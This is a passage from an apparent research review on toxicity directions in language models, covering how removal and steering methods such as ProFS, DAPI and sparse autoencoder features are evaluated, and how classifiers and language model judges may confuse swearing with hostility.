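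The removed directions seem to capture crude vocabulary, judging by the words they promote. At layer 14 of GPT-2, the top words for the first singular vector are obscenities, and those for the second include "damn", "kinda" and "stupid". The third and fourth, which the GPT-2 edit leaves in place, promote words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization". The training pairs suggest why crude words come first. In one pair, the toxic text is full of vulgar words but ends by praising its subject as "pretty damn funny". In another, the text used as the toxic example is a harmless passage about netball.

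Uppaal and colleagues asked whether the edit might remove only toxic words and leave a model that expresses toxic opinions politely. To check, they gave an edited Mistral prompts with malicious intent but no toxic words, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's Wi-Fi network, which the model refused. But they had edited this model using general preference data instead of the toxicity pairs, and refusing to help with a crime is different from not expressing contempt, so polite hostility remains untested.

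When asked about the history of a swear word, a Mistral model edited with the toxicity pairs answered and used the word several times. The edit therefore doesn't work like a banned-word list, although attention may have copied the word from the question.

### Why wrong labels hardly matter

Uppaal and colleagues swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in some of the pairs to see how much ProFS depends on correct labels. With half the labels wrong, ProFS still lowered GPT-2's toxicity to 28.2%, almost as far as with correct labels. DPO, trained on labels with the same error rate, raised it to 51.4%.

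Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of its row in T. The singular vectors depend only on TᵀT, which sums the product of each row with itself, so the sign cancels. The labels still affect μ, but only slightly, because the toxic and non-toxic averages point in almost the same direction.

Uppaal and colleagues present this as robustness to noise, which is useful in practice. It also means that ProFS makes almost no use of information about which text in a pair is toxic. It finds the directions along which the two texts differ most, so if the pairs differed mainly in formality, it would find directions related to formality.

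The labels in the pairs hardly matter. However, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the toxic texts and the Detoxify score both trace back to Jigsaw comments, so an emphasis on swearing in those comments could have influenced both.

### One toxicity probe or several

For their method, DAPI, Cho and colleagues trained separate probes for insults, threats and obscenity on GPT-2 Large. If toxicity were a single direction, these probes should all point roughly the same way. The insult and obscenity probes had a cosine similarity of 0.76, but the obscenity and threat probes had a similarity of only 0.18. Some of the similarity between the insult and obscenity probes comes from the labels. Comments with a specific category label have almost two such labels on average, so these two probes learned partly from the same comments.

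DAPI adds a fifth probe for toxic comments that fit none of the four categories. It steers the model rather than ablating directions. At each step of generation, it subtracts only the probe most similar to the current activations, or none if all the similarities are negative. The table uses Perspective scores to compare steering with several probes to steering with one, both at a fixed strength.

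| Type of prompt | Unsteered | One probe | Several probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |
| Identity attack | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |

Relative to the unsteered score, the single probe works best on obscene prompts and insults, which are broadly the crude categories, and worst on identity attacks.

Using several probes barely helps with obscene prompts but roughly halves the remaining score in the other three groups. If the several-probe method only intervened more strongly, the obscene group should have improved too. Therefore, some of what Perspective measures in threats and identity attacks seems to lie along directions that the single probe mostly misses.

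Those directions may represent topics more than attitudes. The threat probe promotes "kill", "stabbing", "deaths" and "fatalities", words that also appear in news reports. Subtracting it could make the model discuss violence less, much as subtracting the identity probe makes it mention gay people less.

The category probes don't account for the whole improvement. Without the fifth probe, the average score was 0.274, worse than the 0.224 for the single probe. The fifth probe's top words are obscenities along with "disgusting", "filthy" and "bastard", so it seems to act as another general toxicity probe. DAPI works best with both general and specific directions.

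Cho and colleagues report that DAPI barely reduces fluency, with perplexity rising from 18.77 to 18.78, compared with 20.11 for the single probe. But they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where DAPI probably subtracts nothing most of the time. Without the fifth probe, perplexity matched the unsteered model's to four decimal places, which suggests that the method never intervened on that text. Human ratings of DAPI's continuations of 100 toxic prompts are more informative. Raters judged them less toxic than the unsteered model's and equally natural.

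### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder offers another way to divide toxicity into parts. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

x ≈ b + h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_Nv_N

Here b is a constant vector, and most of the numbers h are zero for any given token. A feature is a direction v together with its number h.

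Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, looked for toxic features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They ran a list of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms through each model, noted which features activated, and used published feature descriptions to discard irrelevant ones. This left three to eight features per layer. Because the search began with these terms, it was unlikely to find a feature for polite contempt.

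Ablating a feature, which means setting its h to zero, lowered the Detoxify score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma, with only a moderate effect on fluency. Steering at the highest strength lowered the score much further, to nearly zero in GPT-2 and 0.11 in Gemma.

Ablating a feature, like ablating GPT-2's toxic neurons, removes only its current contribution. At every token, steering at strength s subtracted s times the feature's highest observed value, so the larger effect of steering compared with ablation doesn't show that the model depends on the feature.

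Removing toxic directions made GPT-2 less fluent. From strength 1.5 upwards, a language model judge rated nearly all of its outputs incoherent, so a toxicity score near zero means little at those strengths. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before at most settings. GPT-2's average accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed even at strength 2.5, so stable benchmark results, which Uppaal and colleagues also report for their larger models, don't guarantee readable text.

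The number of toxic directions found also depends on the size of the dictionary. In Gemma, Goyal and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Steering with the best single feature from the larger dictionary left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with the best one from the smaller, apparently because the larger dictionary had split a broad toxic feature into narrower ones. Steering with the sum of the toxic features reduced the gap to 0.01. We therefore can't tell whether the model has one toxic direction or several by counting the features in a dictionary.

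### Does each layer have its own direction?

In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) trained toxicity probes at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B and compared their weight vectors. Most pairs from non-adjacent layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, especially in the early layers, while vectors from the late layers were more similar. They conclude that the toxicity direction rotates from layer to layer, so no single direction can describe toxicity at every layer.

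Directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5 can still share a lot of structure. With 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Probe weights also adjust for whatever interferes with classification, which can change from layer to layer even if toxicity keeps the same direction. Comparing difference-of-means directions across layers would avoid much of this problem.

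Atil and colleagues then fine-tuned four models so that their activations on toxic text would become perpendicular to each chosen layer's probe. For activations xᵢ and probe weights wᵢ at layer i, training reduced

loss = Σᵢ (xᵢ·wᵢ)²

while keeping activations on ordinary text close to the original ones. This resembles ablation but changes the weights through training. In Llama, targeting one or two layers left toxicity near its original level, while targeting three or more lowered it further on average. The choice of layers mattered nearly as much as their number.

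This fits the idea that later layers can restore what an edit removes from one layer. But the probes and the classifier that scored the outputs were both trained on the labelled TRuST dataset, so the test is partly circular. In Olmo3-7B, toxicity fell even though the loss in the late layers rose sharply during training. The loss squares the component, so it also rises when activations overshoot to the non-toxic side. The lower toxicity in that model may therefore not have come from removing the direction.

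Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, argue that all layers share a toxic subspace. They applied singular value decomposition to toxic and non-toxic pairs in GPT-2 Medium and a small Qwen3 model, much as ProFS does. Only the middle layers produced top directions that promote toxic words. Some of these directions were nearly identical in neighbouring layers, with cosines close to 1, but others were less similar.

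Part of their evidence for sharing follows from arithmetic. They added 100 times a middle-layer direction d to the average activation x from an early or late layer and projected the result onto the vocabulary. The top words became obscenities. If E is the matrix of output vectors for all tokens, the projection is

E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100Ed

When the multiple is large enough, Ed determines the top words no matter which layer x comes from. The same would happen with a direction that no other layer uses.

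Duan and colleagues' removal method, GLOSS, ranks directions from all layers by how many of the words each one promotes most are on a list of bad words. It combines the highest-ranked directions into a single subspace and projects that out of every MLP. They report lower toxicity with GLOSS than with ProFS across six models. But the ranking selects for profanity, and directions that promote the same words are likely to point the same way. In an earlier version of the study, they found that GPT-2's five highest-ranked directions had pairwise cosine similarities close to 1.

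The two studies may therefore be compatible. Swearing depends on particular output words, so it could have a fairly stable direction from the middle layers onwards, while other parts of toxicity may be represented differently from layer to layer. Comparing directions across layers, separately for swearing and for hostile text without swear words, would test this.

### What a failed or successful removal means

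If removing a direction leaves toxicity unchanged, the model may never have used that direction, or other directions may carry the same information. For example, suppose a swear word's score is 2a + 2b, where a and b are the activation's components along two directions. In a hostile context, a and b are both 3, so the word scores 12. If the only alternative scores 5, the model chooses the swear word with probability 99.9%.

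Removing either direction alone lowers the word's score to 6, which is still higher than the competing word's 5. A model that always picks the most likely word would write the same text, so the direction would seem not to matter. Measuring the word's probability would reveal part of the effect, since it falls to 73%. Removing both directions lowers the probability to less than 1%.

Silencing toxic neurons in GPT-2 also had little effect. Duan and colleagues found the same in Qwen3, where silencing 500 toxic neurons lowered toxicity by only 0.04. They argue that the other neurons compensate, but the effect would also be small if the silenced neurons contributed little to toxicity.

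ProFS's small effect on OPT is just as hard to interpret. The ten removed directions may have been the wrong ones for OPT, attention may have supplied the same information, or OPT may depend on toxic directions less than GPT-2 does. A new probe trained on the edited model's activations would help. If the probe could no longer separate toxic from non-toxic text but the output stayed toxic, the removed information would seem unnecessary for toxic output. If the probe could still separate them well, the removal would have been incomplete and the test inconclusive.

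A successful removal shows that something along the direction affects the score, but it could be a correlate of hostility, such as swearing. ProFS makes this easy to check because it depends little on labels and works with about 50 pairs. A researcher could write some pairs that differ only in swearing, such as "pretty damn funny" and "pretty funny", and others that differ in contempt but contain no swear words. They could then remove the directions found from each set and have people rate the hostility of the outputs, which would show how much of the effect comes from swearing.

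## One intervention scored by several judges

A simple way to check a steering result is to score the same outputs with scorers built in different ways. Classifiers and language model judges both show that difference-of-means steering lowers toxicity, but their scores differ on how much it does so and how much a more elaborate version of the method adds. Several of these scorers penalise swearing, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Separating swearing from hostility requires texts that have one without the other, and no published study seems to have steered a model with a direction made from such texts.

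### A classifier and a language model judge

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, tested Mean-AcT, which subtracts the full difference of means at every layer instead of at only one. A shift at one layer changes the activations that reach the next, so they computed the differences from the first layer to the last, each time running the model with the earlier shifts in place.

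Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and two scorers counted the toxic continuations. One was the s-nlp RoBERTa classifier, trained on Jigsaw comments. The other was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used as a zero-shot judge and instructed to answer "yes" only if a sentence was toxic, with no definition of toxicity and no examples. The table gives the share of outputs each scorer counted as toxic, and includes AURA, which weakens the neurons that detect toxic text.

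| Model and method | Classifier | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Mean-AcT on attention outputs | 4.08% → 1.06% (−74%) | 13.25% → 5.14% (−61%) |
| Gemma, Mean-AcT after normalisation | 4.17% → 0.54% (−87%) | 13.42% → 4.10% (−69%) |
| Gemma, AURA | 4.17% → 2.12% (−49%) | 13.42% → 9.04% (−33%) |
| Llama, Mean-AcT on attention outputs | 5.80% → 1.38% (−76%) | 15.00% → 5.60% (−63%) |
| Llama, AURA | 5.80% → 1.90% (−67%) | 15.00% → 8.12% (−46%) |

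Before steering, the judge flagged about 133 of every 1,000 Gemma outputs, about three times as many as the classifier. The classifier flagged 41, so the judge alone flagged at least 92. After Mean-AcT on Gemma's attention outputs, the judge flagged about 51 in total, about five times as many as the classifier. The number that only the judge flagged therefore fell by at least 41. Mean-AcT must have changed more than the texts that the classifier flagged, which is good evidence that its effect goes beyond satisfying one classifier, but not that hostility fell. The judge had no definition of toxicity, so it may have flagged mild swearing or unpleasant subjects that the classifier let through.

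In every row the judge's rate fell by a smaller percentage than the classifier's. This could be because the classifier misses some hostility that the judge catches, or because the judge wrongly flags a fixed share of outputs whether or not the model is steered. If that share were 2.3%, subtracting it from both of the judge's rates in the first row would leave 10.95% and 2.84%, a fall of 74%, the same as the classifier's. Someone would have to read the outputs that the judge still flags to tell the two explanations apart.

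In the Llama rows, the judge is also the instruction-tuned version of the steered model, so the two may share blind spots. The Gemma rows don't have this problem and show much the same pattern.

### Plain steering and four scorers

Makarov used more varied scorers on outputs from Gemma-2-2B and IBM's Granite-3.1-2B. Each model continued 3,000 toxic prompts, always choosing the most likely token, with a plain difference of means added at the middle layer. The main scorer was toxic-bert, the Detoxify model trained on Jigsaw's 2018 comments.

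At strength 1, the average toxicity score fell by 45% in Gemma and 42% in Granite. At strength 3, it fell by 85% in Gemma (from 0.167 to 0.025) and 76% in Granite (from 0.213 to 0.050). The number of Gemma continuations that scored at least 0.5 fell from about 465 to 50. Makarov warns that steering may remove exactly what toxic-bert detects, because the vector and toxic-bert both come from Jigsaw comments. Makarov therefore added three scorers.

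One judge is a RoBERTa classifier trained on tweets that people had labelled as offensive or not. Another is a RoBERTa classifier trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of about 274,000 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. According to *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), GPT-3 wrote the statements from examples that people had selected, and the toxic ones are implicit hate speech. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) chose the same classifier for a website whose users might have learned to avoid moderation, because the classifier can detect coded language, stereotypes and subtle dehumanisation.

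A scorer for implicit toxicity usefully complements one trained on Jigsaw comments, because standard classifiers do worse on implicit hate than on explicit hate (*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, 2026). But ToxiGen's statements are all about groups, so a classifier trained on them may be less reliable when a continuation insults one person. Such insults are probably common in continuations of RealToxicityPrompts.

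The remaining scorer, JEV, is a commercial model that answers a yes-or-no question about a text with a probability. Makarov asked it whether each text was toxic, defined as "rude, disrespectful, insulting, hateful, obscene or threatening" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition closely follows Jigsaw's. It counts an obscene text as toxic even if the text attacks nobody, so JEV is not a neutral check on swearing, regardless of what its undisclosed training data contains.

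On unsteered outputs, the scorers ranked texts similarly. The rank correlation with toxic-bert was about 0.8 for the offensive-tweet classifier and about 0.7 for ToxiGen and JEV, where 1 means an identical order.

Makarov's paper reports the fall from no steering to plain steering only for toxic-bert, so there is no equivalent of the 85% and 76% for these three scorers. It uses them to compare steering methods with each other. In one comparison, Makarov looked for the strength at which plain steering reached the same score as another method, using only the range where plain steering was still lowering the score. This was done for each scorer, so plain steering must have lowered all four scores, but by how much is unclear for these three.

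### A gain that shrinks under other scorers

The other method replaces the single vector with a different push for each token. It sorts the activations of tokens from toxic comments into 32 clusters, does the same for non-toxic comments, and pairs toxic clusters with nearby non-toxic ones. Each toxic cluster i then has its own displacement Dᵢ, from its centre to the average centre of its partners. During generation, an activation x changes as follows:

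x → x + α Σᵢ wᵢ(x)Dᵢ

The weights wᵢ(x) add up to 1 and are largest for the clusters closest to x.

This is closer to plain steering than it looks. Let pᵢ be the share of toxic tokens in cluster i. Averaging the clusters' centres with these shares as weights gives the mean of all toxic tokens. The pairing sends each non-toxic cluster an amount equal to its own size, so averaging the destinations with the weights pᵢ gives the mean of all non-toxic tokens. Therefore

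Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = mean(non-toxic) − mean(toxic)

If every token's weights equalled the cluster sizes, the selective method would give every token the plain difference of means. It can improve on that only by giving a token weights that differ from the cluster sizes.

Selective steering improved on plain steering as measured by toxic-bert, but the size of the improvement depended on the scorer. The table gives the change in each scorer's average when selective steering replaces plain steering at the same strength.

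| Scorer | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert (Jigsaw comments) | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Offensive tweets | −3% | −9% | −7% | −18% |
| ToxiGen | −12% | −21% | −28% | −56% |

All the Granite results were statistically significant after Makarov corrected for multiple tests. On Gemma, the offensive-tweet result was significant only at strength 3, and neither ToxiGen result was significant.

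JEV also scored these outputs, but Makarov used it only to compare fluency at equal toxicity. Plain steering needs a higher strength to match the selective method's toxicity score, which makes its text less fluent. When toxicity was matched by toxic-bert score, the selective method's perplexity at strength 3 was 7.2% lower than plain steering's on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite. When it was matched by JEV score, perplexity was 4.8% and 6.4% lower.

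Makarov suggests that the selective method's advantage on Gemma may depend largely on profanity and slurs, citing the weaker ToxiGen result and the contents of the clusters. Most of the largest clusters consist of common words such as "the" and "of", while those with the longest displacements contain profanity, slurs and strings of repeated symbols.

One sample prompt uses profanity to describe how bad the holidays can be. With plain steering, Gemma finished the sentence with "suck" and then wrote sympathetically about sadness and grief. The toxic-bert classifier scored that text 0.890. With selective steering, Gemma wrote that the holidays can "be stressful", which scored 0.001. The score fell by almost the maximum possible amount, although neither text was hostile to anyone.

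Four of the six sample prompts contain swearing about a thing, such as a stadium or a bar. Another calls a man an idiot, and there selective steering did remove a repeated insult. Makarov chose prompts on which the selective method did much better than plain steering, so the samples show where its advantage can come from but not how often it comes from there.

The averages are harder to interpret, partly because percentage reductions from different scorers aren't comparable. Suppose plain steering leaves 2% of texts toxic and selective steering leaves 1%. If a scorer gives toxic texts 1 and harmless ones 0, the average score falls by 50%. If it gives them 0.8 and 0.2 instead, the average falls from 0.212 to 0.206, or about 3%. The small percentages for offensive tweets could therefore come from a scorer that gives ordinary text a fairly high score. The ToxiGen result on Gemma could also be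 a real improvement that the test was too weak to confirm, since plain steering left few toxic outputs.

The profanity explanation fits Granite less well, because selective steering lowered its ToxiGen score by nearly as much as its toxic-bert score. If the benefit came only from reduced swearing, the ToxiGen scorer, which was built to detect implicit hate, should have shown a much smaller drop, unless it also penalises swearing. Makarov has no human ratings that could settle the question.

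### What a judge's instructions count as toxic

A toxicity classifier scores text by the standard it learned from its training labels, while a language model judge can follow a written definition. Saadatinia and colleagues used both to test CircuitSteer. This method identifies sparse autoencoder features in neighbouring layers that are active on the same toxic texts and point in similar directions, then averages their directions into one steering vector per layer. The main results were scored with the classifier Detoxify, and GPT-5.4-mini separately rated toxicity and fluency from 0 to 2.

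The judge's instructions list attacks on people's identity, harassment, threats, encouragement of self-harm, sexual violence and dehumanisation. They include swearing only as "Profanity combined with direct attack intent", so swearing about the weather should get a toxicity rating of 0.

Other instructions define toxicity differently. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which asks language models to reproduce Jigsaw's labels, lists obscene profanity as a separate category of toxicity. The policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026) includes coded language, mockery and seemingly neutral statements that marginalise a group, but exempts text quoted for analysis. An edit that removes swear words from harmless complaints would lower toxicity under *Noisy but Valid*'s definition but not under CircuitSteer's. Under the *Jagged Judges* policy, a polite remark that a group doesn't belong in the country would probably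 count as toxic.

The choice would probably matter for CircuitSteer's own results. Saadatinia and colleagues print the five outputs from RealToxicityPrompts whose Detoxify score CircuitSteer lowered most:

- The score fell by 0.934 when a photographer's crude joke about their own behaviour became a remark about being fully booked.
- It fell by 0.585 when a driver's complaint about a seat lost the words "sucks" and "Hell".
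- It fell by 0.375 when a medical explanation lost a personal aside about how awful an infection had been.
- It fell by 0.309 when a statement that some people would burn in hell became a remark about their lack of common sense.
- It fell by 0.225 when an angry comment about white writers lost the phrase "pissed me off".

The printed excerpts for the three largest reductions contain no attack on anyone. A judge that followed CircuitSteer's toxicity instructions should have rated those texts near 0 both before and after steering. The paper gives no judge ratings for them, and five extreme cases are too few to show how much of the average reduction comes from texts like these. The cases do show that swearing without hostility can produce the largest changes in a Detoxify score.

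A judge may still count swearing as toxic when the definition excludes it. GPT-5.4-mini gave a rating of 2.0, reserved for extremely toxic, violent or abusive text, to an output in which the unsteered Gemma continued a complaint about repeated links to a website. In the continuation, the writer swears about what the website's owners do and would rather die than work for them. The printed part contains no threats or encouragement of self-harm. Unless the rest of the output is much worse, the judge seems to have based its rating on the swearing and the mention of suicide instead of the definition.

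### What language model judges get wrong

In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), the language model judge produced more false positives than false negatives. It disagreed with human labels on 13.6% of about 7,800 texts. It labelled 748 texts as hate that people had labelled as harmless, and missed 270 that people had labelled as hate.

The judge's errors also varied by target group. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts it flags with the share of flagged texts that are hateful, was about 0.96 for texts about Christians, 0.76 for Black people and 0.75 for Asian people. Steering that changes which groups a model mentions could therefore change the measured toxicity even if the text stays equally hostile.

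*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that all seven language models it tested were too likely to label a comment toxic if it addressed someone directly. Deeper replies in online discussions address people more often, so labels from one of the models, Anthropic's Haiku, showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while human labels showed a slight decline of 0.12 points. Rewriting "you" in the third person removed two thirds of the false rise.

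This error could easily affect a steering experiment. The toxicity direction probably includes direct address, because people often address the person they are insulting online. Subtracting the direction might turn a reply into a description of events, much as Jorgensen and colleagues' steered outputs shifted towards stories. A judge that scores text as more toxic when it contains "you" would then give the output a lower score, even if it were just as hostile but towards a character instead of the reader.

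Researchers usually validate a judge by reporting its agreement with human labels, often as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. This would not reveal the problem. *"You" Is Not Toxic* proves that a judge with a given kappa can be almost arbitrarily wrong about how toxicity changes with some other variable. Steering strength is one such variable, so a researcher needs human labels for both steered and unsteered outputs to see whether the judge's errors change between them.

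Topic can cause similar errors. In the known example, from *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), language models labelled too many TikTok comments about border control as hateful. That topic accounted for only about 3% of the disagreements with human labels, so removing it hardly changed the overall results. Such an error could matter more if a toxicity direction shifts text away from one controversial subject.

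Judges also miss some hostility. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* cites work in which GPT-4o often misread hateful metaphors. If steering replaced insults with hateful metaphors, a classifier and a language model judge could both score the result as an improvement.

### A direction with swearing held constant

More scorers can't fully solve the problem, because they may all react to the same words. A crossed test instead varies hostility and swearing independently. It needs four groups of text, matched as closely as possible in every other way:

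| | With swearing | Without swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | "People like you should damn well leave this to others." | "People like you should leave this to others." |
| Friendly | "People like you should damn well do this more often." | "People like you should do this more often." |

These invented sentences all address the reader, so a bias against "you" affects them equally. A real set would need stronger swear words, many topics and several kinds of hostility.

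Write m(H+) for the mean activation on hostile text with swearing, m(H−) for hostile text without it, and m(F+) and m(F−) for the friendly groups. A hostility direction with swearing held constant is then

h = ½[m(H+) − m(F+)] + ½[m(H−) − m(F−)]

Each bracket compares texts that are the same in swearing, so the average effect of swearing cancels. The corresponding swearing direction holds hostility constant:

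s = ½[m(H+) − m(H−)] + ½[m(F+) − m(F−)]

The two brackets in h should also point roughly the same way. If they don't, the model represents an insult with swearing as something other than hostility plus swearing, and a single hostility direction is a poor summary.

An ordinary difference of means mixes h and s. Suppose 80% of the comments labelled toxic are hostile and 60% contain swearing, compared with 5% and 5% of the non-toxic comments. If the two effects simply add up, then

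d = (0.80 − 0.05)h + (0.60 − 0.05)s = 0.75h + 0.55s

Subtracting d then moves the activations away from swearing nearly as much as from hostility.

Balancing the texts doesn't guarantee that h and s are perpendicular, because the model may still associate swearing with hostility. As with sentiment, a researcher can subtract from h its component along s and test whether the remainder still reduces hostility.

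### What each explanation predicts

The test itself subtracts d while the model continues new prompts from each of the four groups. People rate how hostile each continuation is, and a word list counts the swearing separately. The main explanations for a lower toxicity score predict different results:

| Prompt | d controls hostility | d controls only swearing | d controls only positive or negative mood |
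|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, with swearing | Less hostile; some swearing may remain | Equally hostile; less swearing | Warmer and probably less hostile |
| Hostile, without swearing | Less hostile | Little change | Warmer and probably less hostile |
| Friendly, with swearing | Little change | Equally friendly; less swearing | Even warmer; swearing may remain |
| Friendly, without swearing | Little change | Little change | Even warmer |

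Hostile prompts without swearing are the best test of whether d does more than remove swear words. Friendly prompts with swearing show whether d removes swear words when there is no hostility to reduce. If d mixes hostility and swearing, the outputs for both groups should change. If the edit mainly breaks the text, fluency should fall in all four combinations of hostile or friendly prompts with or without swearing.

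The four groups separate mood from hostility less well, since friendly text may have little room to become warmer. A fifth group of sad or disappointed texts that blame nobody would help, because a direction that controls mood should make them more cheerful, while one that controls hostility should leave them sad.

The same prompts should also be continued with h, s and a random direction of the same length. If subtracting s lowers the toxicity score as much as subtracting d but leaves rated hostility unchanged, the score is falling because there is less swearing. Adding h to the friendly prompts without swearing would test whether h can produce contempt on its own.

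The four groups can also show how much each scorer depends on swearing before any steering. Suppose a scorer rates texts with swearing 0.6 higher on average than equally hostile texts without it. If steering lowers the share of outputs with swearing from 50% to 10%, that change alone should lower the average score by about 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Reduced swearing would then explain almost all of a measured fall of 0.25, but a fall of 0.40 would leave 0.16 that reduced hostility could explain.

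A researcher needs about 350 human ratings per group for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in hostile continuations from 40% to 30%. Rating steered and unsteered continuations of the same prompt can reduce that number.

### Existing test sets and the nearest attempts

Some suitable text already exists in HateCheck, a set of short tests for hate speech classifiers, and *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), which uses a language model to write more varied examples. GPT-HateCheck's categories include hate expressed with profanity, non-hateful profanity, and implicit derogation. An automatic check screens the implicit examples for obscene language. The dataset also includes harmless statements that name the same groups, such as one expressing pride in fighting for trans rights.

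These categories roughly fill the four groups, but they aren't balanced in mood. One harmless example with swearing is a complaint about an uncomfortable chair, while many without swearing express support. A direction built from these examples could mix swearing with complaint.

Tweets offer more natural text. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes Latent Hatred, which contains 6,346 tweets labelled as implicit hate, each with a written explanation of what it implies. It also describes a set of tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The offensive tweets could supply abuse that isn't aimed at a group, but someone would have to sort them by hostility and swearing, because the labels don't distinguish the two.

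No published steering study seems to have used such sets for the full crossed test. Li, Chen and colleagues used ToxiGen in their 4chan experiment, but they didn't vary swearing separately or have people rate the remaining hostility.

*From Directions to Cones* (2025) also computed a difference of means from ToxiGen's toxic and benign statements and ablated it in a model. The model no longer gave outright refusals, but it still did not write toxic text. Ablating another direction, based on the difference between two models' activations, made the output unintelligible. The study concluded that it had not found a valid toxicity direction.

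That conclusion doesn't rule out a direction for implicit hostility. Removing a direction that promotes toxicity should make toxic output less likely, so we would expect the model to still not produce toxic text whether or not the direction promoted toxicity. The loss of outright refusals suggests that the direction captured part of how the model recognises requests it should decline. Subtracting the direction from a model that already writes hostile text would have been a better test.

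Some evidence suggests that researchers could find such a direction. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested a linear probe on the output of NV-Embed, a language model adapted to represent whole texts as vectors. The probe's F1 score on ToxiGen's statements was only 2 points lower than that of a fully fine-tuned version of the model. A linear boundary can therefore separate the vectors of much implicit hate from those of harmless statements about the same groups. Researchers have not yet tested whether a model that generates text uses a similar direction to write implicit hate.

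## When pushing either way lowers the toxicity score

If a direction controls toxicity, adding it should raise the toxicity score and subtracting it should lower the score. Most toxicity experiments only subtract. In a model that generates proteins, researchers both added and subtracted a direction, and the toxicity score fell each time, apparently because the edits damaged the output. Damaged output can also lower a language model's toxicity score. Researchers have also steered language models towards toxicity, but they mostly added swearing.

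### What the sign test can rule out

Let f(α) be the average toxicity score after adding αd to the activations, where d is the toxic mean minus the non-toxic mean. The effect of a push has a part that reverses when the push reverses and a part that doesn't:

directional part = [f(α) − f(−α)] / 2

shared part = [f(α) + f(−α)] / 2 − f(0)

Adding d changes the score by the shared part plus the directional part, and subtracting d changes it by the shared part minus the directional part. The table gives three invented cases, each with an unsteered score of 0.40.

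| | Score after adding d | Score after subtracting d | Directional part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d controls the score | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Any push breaks the text | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.025 | −0.275 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.175 | −0.125 |

A researcher who only subtracted d would see the biggest fall (0.30) in the two cases where the push breaks the text.

The limits of the scale can also create a shared part. Harmless prompts may start with a score near zero, which can hardly fall, and prompts that nearly always lead to abuse start with a score that can hardly rise. Prompts with mid-range scores are therefore best for testing both directions.

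If a direction passes the sign test, damage to the model probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The test doesn't show whether the direction represents hostility or swearing, because adding a pure swearing direction would also raise most toxicity scores.

### A protein model that fails the test

In *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*, Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) tested both signs on ProGen2, a model that generates proteins as sequences of amino acids, much as a language model generates words. They counted a protein as "toxic" if a classifier predicted that it was a toxin, so the experiment is an analogy for the method and not evidence about abusive language.

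Researchers computed the difference between the mean activations for toxic and non-toxic proteins, then either added it or ablated it at every layer. Adding it should have raised the share of sequences that a classifier labelled toxic, and ablating it should have lowered that share. Both edits lowered it sharply.

Sequence quality also fell. A second protein model rated the sequences as less like natural proteins, and a structure-prediction program rated them as less likely to fold into a definite shape. The toxin classifier relies partly on predicted structure, so it probably classifies degraded sequences as harmless.

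To guard against this, Fernández Burda and colleagues generated 300 sequences per condition and scored only the 200 most predictable to the original model. The toxicity score still fell when they pushed in either direction. One possible reason is that repetitive sequences are easy to predict and so pass this filter, though the paper doesn't report how repetitive the sequences were.

When Fernández Burda and colleagues edited one layer at a time, only the last layers (26 and 27) responded as expected, with more predicted toxins after addition and fewer after ablation. This suggests that adding a vector at every layer didn't fail only because the additions accumulated in the residual stream and pushed too hard. Almost no computation remains after layers 26 and 27, so the direction there probably affects the choice of the next amino acid, much as subtracting a vector at GPT-2's last layer affects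 the choice of the next word.

Setting the component to zero during ablation could also cause the problem, so they tried a version that first resets the component to its non-toxic average and then adds a chosen multiple of the direction. Toxicity didn't rise steadily with the multiple, and quality fell here too, so the choice of zero can't be the whole problem.

Probes could tell toxins from other proteins using the model's activations. Their accuracy rose with depth and levelled off in the middle to final layers. But as with the invented names in Gemma, a direction that separated the two groups gave little control over the output.

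### Broken text with a low toxicity score

Makarov found the same danger in text when steering away from toxicity. One version of the selective method pairs toxic with non-toxic clusters so loosely that every toxic cluster moves towards nearly the same point. At strength 3, its continuations collapsed into repeated fragments or drifted off topic. One Gemma continuation was mostly "of", "the" and full stops, and it scored 0.002 for toxicity.

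On Granite at strength 2, the blurred version left 36% less toxicity than the sharp version, but the blurred version was the one breaking the text. Choosing between them by toxicity score alone would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

Makarov detected the collapse with distinct-4, the share of four-word sequences that are distinct. Text that repeats no four-word sequence scores 1. "I like the sea" written three times in a row has nine four-word sequences, but only four different ones, so it scores 4/9 ≈ 0.44.

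| Distinct-4 | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
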